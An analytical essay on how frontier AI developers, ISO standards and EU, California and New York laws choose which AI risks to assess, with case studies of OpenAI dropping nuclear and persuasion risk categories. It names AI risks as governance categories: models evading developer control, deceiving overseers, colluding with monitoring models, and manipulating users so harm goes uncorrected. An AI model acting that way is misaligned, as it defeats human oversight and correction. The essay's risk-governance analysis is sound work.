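The payroll company excluded secure coding after it had assessed its risks. Frontier developers mostly work in the opposite order, choosing a short list of risks and then assessing those in depth, which makes a wrong exclusion harder to spot. If the payroll company wrongly excludes a control, the risk is still in its assessment, and an auditor may notice that nothing addresses it. A developer that wrongly excludes a risk sets no threshold for it, runs no tests and writes no report on the safeguards, so its later documents look complete.

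OpenAI says it decides which risk categories to track through a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research, academics, industry bodies and the US government. But it publishes neither the full set of risks it considered nor its findings on each, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI examined and rejected the risks it doesn't name or never considered them.

The standards have a similar gap. Annex A lists controls, and an organisation has to identify its own risks. If the payroll company overlooks fire, it might think of it only on reaching the entry on backups. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to a list of risks. It suggests objectives, such as safety and fairness, and sources of risk, such as a high level of automation. But Annex C is only guidance, so an organisation can ignore an entry without giving a reason. A developer could therefore fill in its Statement of Applicability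 under ISO/IEC 42001 correctly and never consider whether its model might help someone build a weapon.

An equivalent rule for frontier AI would need a reference list of risks and would require developers to give a written reason for each one they don't test for. The list could start from the AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues compiled from published classifications of AI risks. It groups its entries into seven domains and about two dozen subdomains. If the list had one entry per subdomain, a developer that tested for three or four of them would have to write about twenty reasons.

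Writing twenty reasons would take far less work than running twenty sets of tests. The developers' argument about limited time and attention applies mainly to testing for everything, and much less to writing a paragraph about each risk they don't test for. OpenAI already publishes system cards of more than 55 pages, such as the one for GPT-5.6. The greater danger is that the paragraphs become boilerplate. A company that has to give twenty reasons may write "not applicable at current capability levels" for most of them, and the rule helps only if someone can reject that answer.

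A reference list could also go out of date. Nine years passed between the last two full editions of ISO/IEC 27001, and a list of AI risks would need updating sooner. SecAware points out that the notes in the 2013 edition described Annex A as both comprehensive and not exhaustive, which is a contradiction. Any list of AI risks would have the same problem. A developer that had answered every row might think it had done enough, even if the list left out the risk that led to the next disaster.

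AI developers also differ from most businesses in who suffers if the decision is wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which compares AI safety practice with risk-management standards, notes that "risk treatment" in ISO's general standard includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. The paper leaves both out of its own term, "risk mitigation", because neither reduces the harm. If the payroll company accepts the risk of a day without email, it bears most of the harm itself, whereas an AI developer that accepts a small risk of a pandemic does so on behalf of people who have no say. A written reason therefore matters more in AI safety than in most of the businesses that have to provide one, and the case for publishing it is stronger.

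### A worked example: nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI's exclusion of nuclear and radiological weapons is a good test of the rule because OpenAI explains this exclusion more fully than most. The first version of its framework, in December 2023, tracked these weapons in the same category as chemical and biological threats. To test o1, a model released in December 2024, for these threats, OpenAI had nine radiological and nuclear specialists question an unreleased version that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A senior member of its national security team recruited the specialists, who trained on the framework's risk levels beforehand.

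Four months later, version 2 of the framework made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category. In this case, OpenAI excluded a risk after assessing it, as the standards do with controls. The table sets out the decision as a row in a Statement might, with extra fields an outsider would want. Neither ISO standard requires a separate approver or review date for each exclusion.

| Field | What OpenAI has published | Answered? |
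|---|---|---|
| Decision | Tracked Category until April 2025, Research Category since | Yes |
| Reason | Expertise is scarce and classified, materials are hard to obtain, and full study requires a classified setting | Yes for nuclear, barely for radiological |
| Evidence | A mention of its own analysis, and earlier expert tests of o1 | Partly |
| Approver | A general procedure for changing the framework | Partly |
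| Review date | Yearly for the framework, no date for this category | Partly |
| Who handles the remaining risk | Safeguards in the models, with no named person or team | Partly |

OpenAI gives two different arguments for excluding nuclear weapons. The first is that a would-be bomb maker faces "significant physical barriers", including access to fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, which suggests that the danger is small whatever the model knows. The second is that full study requires a classified setting, which suggests that the danger may be large but is hard to measure. Evidence that smugglers could obtain fissile material would undermine only the first argument, while a government laboratory's offer to run classified tests would undermine only the second. OpenAI doesn't say which of its five criteria the risk failed, so a critic has to answer both.

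Neither argument works well for radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so its maker needs no fissile material or classified design. OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct" and says its nuclear work informs its work on them. It prioritizes nuclear risks because its analysis suggests they are substantially more severe. Perhaps it believes a dirty bomb would kill too few people to meet its severity threshold, which would be a good reason, but it doesn't say so. Whoever filled in the table would have seen this gap if each weapon had its own row.

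OpenAI doesn't explain what it learned from the o1 tests or why it couldn't repeat them. It had nine experts question the model, which is a measurement of some kind, though not a full study, and it did this without needing to publish anything classified. OpenAI could usefully have reported in the framework that the results were reassuring, or that the experts could not judge the answers without using secret information.

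OpenAI's leadership approves changes to the framework, which normally go through the Safety Advisory Group first. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board of directors can reverse those decisions. OpenAI gives no approval date for the nuclear change specifically and doesn't record whether anyone objected to it.

OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, so the first review of version 2 was due by April 2026. It may have held the review and changed nothing. In its Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI repeated the passage on nuclear weapons almost word for word. It may have reconsidered the question or copied the text. The Governance Framework has a better procedure for changes, under which OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days with the justification for each material update. A future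 decision to drop a risk from that document should therefore come with a dated reason, if OpenAI considers the change material.

To address the remaining risk, OpenAI says it builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk weapons queries and tests how well the models refuse. If a model turned out to be dangerous in this area, the framework's possible response is to "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government, whereas for autonomous replication it is to make the risk a Tracked Category. OpenAI sets no capability level for nuclear weapons that would trigger either response.

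No person or team is named as responsible for the nuclear work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An outsider who wanted to know whether the nuclear research had continued would not know which person or team to ask about.

### A stricter rule for excluded risks

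In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for excluding risks as well as controls. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They criticise developers' frameworks for departing from established practice without clear justification, and in particular for lacking a systematic way to identify risks. Under their proposal, a developer would start with the known risks in the research literature, using sources such as the AI Risk Repository. It could exclude a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it would have to justify and document the decision.

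This moves the burden of proof to whoever wants to exclude a risk. Campos and colleagues start with the risk on the list and keep it there if there is doubt, whereas OpenAI can leave a risk off if it doubts that any single criterion is met. OpenAI's nuclear exclusion would probably fail their test, since the company accepts that these weapons could cause severe harm and does not claim that scientists agree the risk from its models is negligible.

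The proposal separates the decision to consider a risk from the decision to examine it in depth. This deals with the objection that a developer could exclude almost nothing because scientists agree on very little about frontier AI. Developers first describe, step by step, how each risk could lead to harm, then concentrate their tests and safeguards on the most severe and probable scenarios. A remote risk might need only a short written scenario and a rough estimate. Testers also probe each model without a fixed list of dangers, to find risks the literature has missed.

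When nobody can measure a risk directly, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate the probability of each step. In a nuclear example with invented numbers, a terrorist group might have a 0.1% chance of obtaining fissile material, then a 20% chance of producing a workable design and a 10% chance of building the bomb. Its overall chance of success would be 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 50,000. If a model doubled the group's chance of producing a design to 40%, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 25,000.

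The calculation lets others check OpenAI's remark about physical barriers. The model has doubled the danger, but the danger is still small because fissile material is so hard to get. If the bomb would kill 100,000 people, the model adds two expected deaths per attempt, and how much that matters depends on how many groups would try. An expert who thought the chance of obtaining material was 1% could substitute that figure, and the result would be ten times larger. The estimates would be rough, and Campos and colleagues concede that linking a model's capabilities to real-world risk in numbers "remains challenging" with current methods. But a rough estimate with explicit assumptions is easier to challenge than a general statement that the barriers are significant.

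A careless exclusion makes a developer's total risk look lower than it is, which helps explain why the rule is so strict. Campos and colleagues want each developer to set a risk tolerance, a total amount of risk that it will not exceed, and to treat it as a budget that different dangers use up. Unlike OpenAI's severity threshold, this budget adds moderate risks together, but an excluded risk counts as zero. Campos and colleagues would then link test results to safeguards. In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A developer that can't achieve the necessary safeguards has to pause development.

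They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does in limiting catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until a regulator does the same for AI, developers would set the figure themselves and publish it.

Campos and colleagues also propose a risk register, which would fill in several fields that OpenAI only partly answers. For each risk, it would list an owner, the level of danger before and after safeguards, and an action plan with a timeline. Under the proposal, the managers who make decisions about risk could not also be the people who advise on them, and auditors would report to the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fills this advisory role, but the leaders it advises choose its members. The register is mainly an internal tool, so the public would still depend on what the company chose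 to disclose.

### What certification does not cover

An organisation chooses the scope of its own certificate, even where it must give a written reason for every exclusion. An AI developer could seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customer-service chatbot and leave model training out of scope. Its Statement might then be accurate in every row without covering the company's most dangerous work. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry, describes the standard as applicable to any organisation of any size that provides or uses products with AI in them, so a shop with a chatbot and a company training a frontier model can hold the same certificate.

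The certificate does at least state its scope. SAP, the German software company, has held one for ISO/IEC 42001 since September 2025. It covers the management system that governs how SAP uses AI and provides it through its products, "in accordance with" version 1.5 of its Statement of Applicability, dated 10 March 2026. Because the certificate specifies the version, SAP could not later exclude another control and claim that the auditors had already approved it. The certificate runs until September 2028, subject to annual audits.

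But the certificate doesn't show which controls SAP excluded. Readers need the Statement for that, which SAP describes as comparing its controls with those in Annex A. Visma Verzuim and Thomas both marked their Statements as public, but neither ISO standard requires publication, and many organisations show theirs only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. High Table, which advises companies on certification, calls the Statement the most requested document after the certificate. It also says a company can obtain an ISO 27001 certificate with very few of the Annex A controls. Two certified companies may therefore protect their data very differently, and customers would need to see both Statements to find out.

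Some of this secrecy is justified. A list of missing security controls is useful to an attacker, and a detailed account of why a model can't yet help build a nuclear weapon might be useful to someone trying to build one. But a published entry could omit such details and still give the general reason, the date and the person responsible. OpenAI's explanation of its nuclear decision shows that a company can discuss even this subject without revealing much.

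The certificate also covers a management system, not a model. An auditor checks that the organisation has a process for assessing AI risks, that staff follow it and that someone reviews the results, but doesn't test whether a particular model can find flaws in a power station's software. A company could follow an excellent process and still release a dangerous model because its experts made an honest mistake. The process does make it easier to find out afterwards who decided what, and on what evidence.

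The company being audited also chooses and pays its certification body, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. ISO does not require certification, and companies usually seek it because their customers ask for it. Those customers are more likely to ask how a supplier protects their data than whether it has considered nuclear terrorism.

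## Laws that fix which risks must be assessed

ISO certification is voluntary, but a company that offers a frontier model in the European Union must comply with the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of such models. California has had a narrower law in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. All three laws limit a developer's freedom to choose which risks it assesses, but the European law limits it much more.

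### How the EU's Code identifies risks

The AI Act is vague about what assessing a systemic risk involves, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral voiced support for it, while Meta said it would not sign.

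The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory first lists candidate risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The Code gives more than a dozen examples, including major accidents, environmental damage, loss of privacy, concentration of power, and non-consensual intimate images.

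The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Sources can include the model's capabilities, such as finding software flaws; its tendencies, such as inventing facts; and circumstances, such as how many people use it.

The signatory uses this analysis to decide which candidate risks are systemic. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility are among six further characteristics that inform the decision, but a risk can be systemic without either. OpenAI's criteria require at least one of the two, so a slow, reversible harm that OpenAI would leave off its list could still count as systemic under the Code.

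Whatever the signatory decides about the other candidates, it must add four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
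- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

### Where companies keep some discretion

Signatories still decide a good deal for themselves. In the earlier example of a model whose faulty medical advice kills 400 people a year, the harm clearly belongs on the list of candidates as a risk to public health, and two of its sources, invented facts and a large number of users, appear in the Code. But the company could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, because weaker ones give bad advice too. A critic could reply that patients trust an advanced model with questions they would never put to a weak one. In doubtful cases, signatories are to interpret the Code's lists in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is, which favours the critic but leaves the decision to the company.

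Signatories also have discretion within the four specified risks. A signatory must write scenarios for each risk, but it chooses an "appropriate" number and level of detail, so most of its CBRN scenarios could be about biology. It would be harder to leave out nuclear weapons entirely. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which test a model on unclassified substitutes. OpenAI's point about classified settings might therefore justify a less complete test, but probably not skipping it.

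Companies also decide how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable. CSET considers it critical that companies set these limits in advance, because then they can't adjust their tolerance just before a launch. However, a company that started with a very permissive limit would have little need to adjust it.

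### What signatories must write down

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe the process it used to identify risks across the five types, explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and describe and justify the systemic risks it found. The company must also provide all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

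Measure 7.3 does not explicitly require companies to give a reason for each candidate risk they rejected, which makes it weaker than a Statement of Applicability. A company could describe a careful process and list the four specified risks without mentioning that it had considered and dismissed a dozen others. The Code partly makes up for this elsewhere by requiring signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. These would presumably include decisions to dismiss a candidate risk.

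Another useful requirement is that the Model Report must justify accepting the remaining risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company assumes that outsiders can't get more out of its model than its own testers can, it should say that its justification fails if they do. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report.

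Signatories must also give each update to their framework or a Model Report a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the document changed. They must reassess their framework at least once a year, and normally have to update the Model Report on their most capable models every six months.

The AI Office sees far more than the public does. It gets the unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it, and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market or shortly afterwards. Companies only have to publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. An outside expert who suspects that a company dismissed a risk too quickly may be unable to check.

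### California and New York

California legislators wrote a definition instead of a procedure. Senate Bill 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

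- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is narrower than it first appears. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in a power grid's software and directs every step of the attack. The model is acting with meaningful human oversight, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. That is strange, since the legislators named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among their concerns at the start of the same law. The definition also doesn't mention manipulation. 400 deaths from faulty medical advice would not count, because they would not happen in one incident or involve any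 of the listed conduct.

California is stricter about marginal risk than some developers are. The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't disregard dangerous information just because a rival's chatbot already provides it. This prevents the baseline from rising with each release, at least for information.

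The law requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework describing their approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security, incident response and the risks of using models internally. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

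But the developer sets the thresholds, and the law does not expressly require a separate one for each kind of conduct in the definition. A company might therefore try to cover nuclear weapons in a sentence. It must also publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to the framework. This gives companies some reason to start with a short list of risks, because they have to explain removing a risk but not leaving it out from the start.

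New York passed a stricter law and then weakened it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops this ban and takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California.

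The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, which may include further publication requirements. The office might be able to use this power to make developers explain which risks they don't assess, without new legislation.

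The table compares the laws, including New York's original version.

| Law | Severity bar | Risks covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | No figure; significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, plus any others the company finds to be systemic | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
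| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | CBRN weapons and autonomous conduct | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
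| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both states' thresholds are far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 had a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The EU sets no figure, so a company can't dismiss a risk because it would kill only 45 people, but a critic also can't cite a figure to show that a risk belongs on the list.

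### Will Congress override the states?

California's law gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, meaning that federal law overrides state rules on the same subject. The White House was urging Congress to do this by March 2026, as Cooley reported, and members of both parties have since drafted bills:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year pre-emption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
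- In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents and auditing developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote, citing Reuters.

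The state laws have survived so far. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. If Congress defined catastrophic risk narrowly in such a standard and overrode the state laws, states could no longer add the risks it had left out.

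### Using the law against an omission

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model and order a recall (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Suppose a Model Report covers the four specified risks but does not mention public mental health, one of the Code's examples. The AI Office could ask for the company's records of how it compiled its list of risks. If the company never considered mental health, it has probably failed to follow Measure 2.1. If it considered the risk and rejected it, the Office can question the reason. The Office can also send the company evidence about the risk, which signatories must consider when compiling their lists.

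Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, send the Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert doesn't by itself force a company to do anything, but it gives the Office a documented reason to investigate.

Incident reports can also reveal omitted risks. A signatory that finds its model led to someone's death, directly or indirectly, must report this to the AI Office within ten days, even if the death didn't result from a risk on its list. It must then consider such incidents when it next identifies risks. California's reporting duty is much narrower, covering harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it and some cases of model theft, loss of control and deception by a model. A developer would have to report a death from bad medical advice in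 Europe but not in California, so California's reports will reveal little about what its definition leaves out.

Under the Code, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. But this access is part of analyzing each risk the company has already identified, so an evaluator who wants to study a risk the company rejected has no clear right to the same access.

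California's ban on false statements may be its most promising tool against an omission. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to have assessed "all catastrophic risks" after skipping radiological weapons could be breaking this rule. It would be harder to pursue a company that never mentioned radiological weapons, so the rule may encourage companies to say less.

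California also has whistleblower protections specific to AI. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, who can take their concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An employee whose complaint is that nobody ran a test will find it difficult to show a specific danger. New York dropped its own whistleblower section when it amended the RAISE Act.

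In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that California treats as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. For a company with $20 billion, it is 0.005%, while the EU's maximum penalty would be $600 million. Some private groups have nonetheless gone to court. Nagle (2026) reported in *Just the Docs* that four non-profits sued five companies in November 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to freeze frontier development over cyberattack and catastrophic risks. A freeze goes far beyond requiring companies to assess another risk, and a court may be reluctant to order one.

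### Should the law contain a list?

The best argument for a legal list is that companies left to choose which risks to assess have not done so consistently. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. California's legislators found that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. A legal list also reduces the competitive pressure that worries Anthropic, because a careful company's rivals must test for the listed risks too.

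The law seems to affect what companies write. OpenAI gave manipulation and loss of control their own headings only in its Governance Framework, which it wrote for legal purposes. But OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that a new heading may not lead to better tests.

A legal list of risks can also go out of date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law regulates ("frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"). The law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office can recommend any change to the state's law in a yearly report, starting in 2028. In Europe, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to make emergency updates in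 rare cases.

AI risks can change a lot in two years. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, OpenAI had never rated a model Critical for cybersecurity, but it did so just fourteen months later. The Code already covered that change because cyber offence was one of its four listed risks. An unlisted risk would be harder to catch. A signatory should still identify it when compiling candidate risks, but only if the company looks carefully or the AI Office points it out.

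The chairs doubted that the Office was equipped to do that. They warned that nobody there seemed responsible for following the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work. They wanted a foresight unit to do this and 100 staff in the AI safety unit.

Another objection is that a legal minimum tends to become the most that anyone does. Legislators have done this too: New York gave up a stricter law largely to match California's. A company's lawyers may likewise treat the Code's four specified risks as the whole task and the search for others as a formality. The danger is greater in California and New York, where the definition of risk is closed and companies don't have to look beyond it. The Code does require a search, but a company has less work to do if it finds nothing new.

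The Code's chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. To limit the chapter's reach, they urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

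This makes sense given limited resources. A unit of 100 people could assign ten to each of ten companies, but if it had to cover 300 models, each person would be responsible for three. A company could then easily submit a list that nobody read closely.

However, the chairs also wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". That would narrow the range of risks covered as well as the number of companies, and it would strengthen the argument that developers can leave out bad medical advice because weaker models give it too. The chairs were following the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the gap comes from the legislation rather than their drafting. Other EU laws may cover some of these harms.

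### Where developers, standards bodies and lawmakers disagree

The three groups differ on whether a company may leave a risk to another of its policies, whether it may postpone assessing a risk that nobody can measure, whether the author of a safety argument may set its scope, and who may check the result.

Developers often leave some risks to other policies, as Meta does with harms that unfold gradually. The ISO standards allow an organisation to manage a risk however it likes, provided that it records the decision and someone accountable accepts the remaining risk. But under the Code, any of the four specified risks can stop a release. A signatory can use other policies to help control such a risk, but it must still assess the risk within its framework and show that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model.

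OpenAI allows assessment of a risk to be delayed if there is no good test for it, whereas the logic of the ISO standards would keep the risk on the list as unfinished work. The Code does not allow such a delay for the four specified risks, and its preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. But a legal duty to define measurable tiers doesn't produce a valid test. A company under pressure to comply might choose something easy to measure that has little to do with the danger, and could then report a reassuring but meaningless result.

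Whoever writes a safety argument still decides at least part of its scope. Developers choose their own scope, and so do organisations that seek ISO certification, although the certificate has to state it. The EU and the two states set some outer limits by law, but the company still writes the scenarios or thresholds within them. The Code mainly adds a requirement that the company state what would make its argument fail.

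Developers, standards bodies and lawmakers disagree most about who may check a developer's risk assessment. Developers prefer to invite experts of their own choosing, and ISO relies on auditors paid by the organisation they audit. In Europe, a public authority can read the unredacted documents and demand access to the model. California and New York rely mostly on publication, incident reports and their Attorneys General. Both states considered compulsory independent audits but dropped them. California removed them from a draft that would have required them from 2030, and New York removed them from a law that Governor Hochul had already signed. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits nationwide.

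## Persuasion, which one developer dropped and another added

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tests for before releasing a model. In September Google added the same risk, which it calls harmful manipulation, to its own list. Both companies had access to much the same research, so they must have disagreed about which harms count or about who should deal with them.

### Two decisions in 2025

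In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and rated models from low to critical on each. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the definitions in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A model would be Critical for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. He describes the High level as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk. A High rating for persuasion could therefore have stopped a launch.

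OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of o1, the model it released in December 2024. In one test, it took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and asked human raters to compare the model's arguments with those of forum members. According to OpenAI's system card, o1 scored at around the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers. In another test, one model played a con artist and tried to talk a second model into handing over money. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have required it to hold the model back.

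Four months later, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. Unlike nuclear weapons, persuasion didn't become a Research Category, so the framework no longer commits the company to studying the risk or developing tests for it.

Google added persuasion on 22 September 2025, in version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said the addition built on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people.

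Google called the new threshold exploratory, and still did in version 3.1, published in April 2026. The threshold may still have a practical effect. In version 3.0, Google explicitly exempted its exploratory thresholds for misalignment from its rules on when a risk is acceptable, but it made no such exemption for manipulation.

Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for a model at the manipulation threshold from level 2 to level "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google made the same change for weapons and cyberattacks, so the increase isn't evidence that the company had become more worried about manipulation in particular.

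### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave three arguments for the removal in a single paragraph. One is that other policies already cover persuasion. Its rules for model behaviour forbid manipulating political views, its usage rules forbid political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effects on users' emotional well-being.

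Another reason is that many of the remedies lie outside the company. OpenAI mentioned its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops technical labels showing where media came from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. These labels could help against a faked video of a candidate, but they would do little against a chatbot that changes someone's mind over a long conversation, because the user already knows where the words come from.

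OpenAI's remaining argument is that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't say which of its five criteria they fail. OpenAI's sentence refers to its definition of severe harm, which suggests the company thinks persuasion wouldn't kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz instead guesses that persuasion failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he calls the only technical explanation he could find.

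OpenAI didn't make persuasion a Research Category, which suggests that it saw little potential for severe harm. Those categories are for abilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. If persuasion had failed only because its harms develop slowly, or because nobody had a good test, OpenAI could have listed it there with nuclear weapons. The omission isn't conclusive, however, because the company doesn't promise to study every risk that qualifies.

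The framework still covers parts of the risk under other names. One Research Category, Long-range Autonomy, includes a model tricking people as part of a cyberattack. Another, Undermining Safeguards, includes a model deceiving its overseers or colluding with other models that are supposed to monitor it. The categories therefore cover persuasion that a model might use against security systems, but not persuasion of the public, which OpenAI leaves to its other research and its misuse investigations.

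### The critics' case and the best reply

Mowshowitz accepted the demotion of nuclear weapons as sensible prioritisation but was "definitely not okay" with the removal of persuasion. He mainly argues that OpenAI is thinking about today's problems, such as propaganda, which society can usually recognise and correct. With a model at the old Critical level, by contrast, people might be unable to reverse the harm because the model had persuaded them not to try. It could also convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't especially persuasive.

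This is a good objection to the way OpenAI uses reversibility. A company can correct a slow harm only if somebody notices it and wants to correct it, and a very persuasive model could interfere with both. But the objection depends on a model being more persuasive than any experiment has yet demonstrated. Mowshowitz answers that a preparedness policy exists to track dangers long before they arrive, so the absence of such a model today is no reason to stop testing for one.

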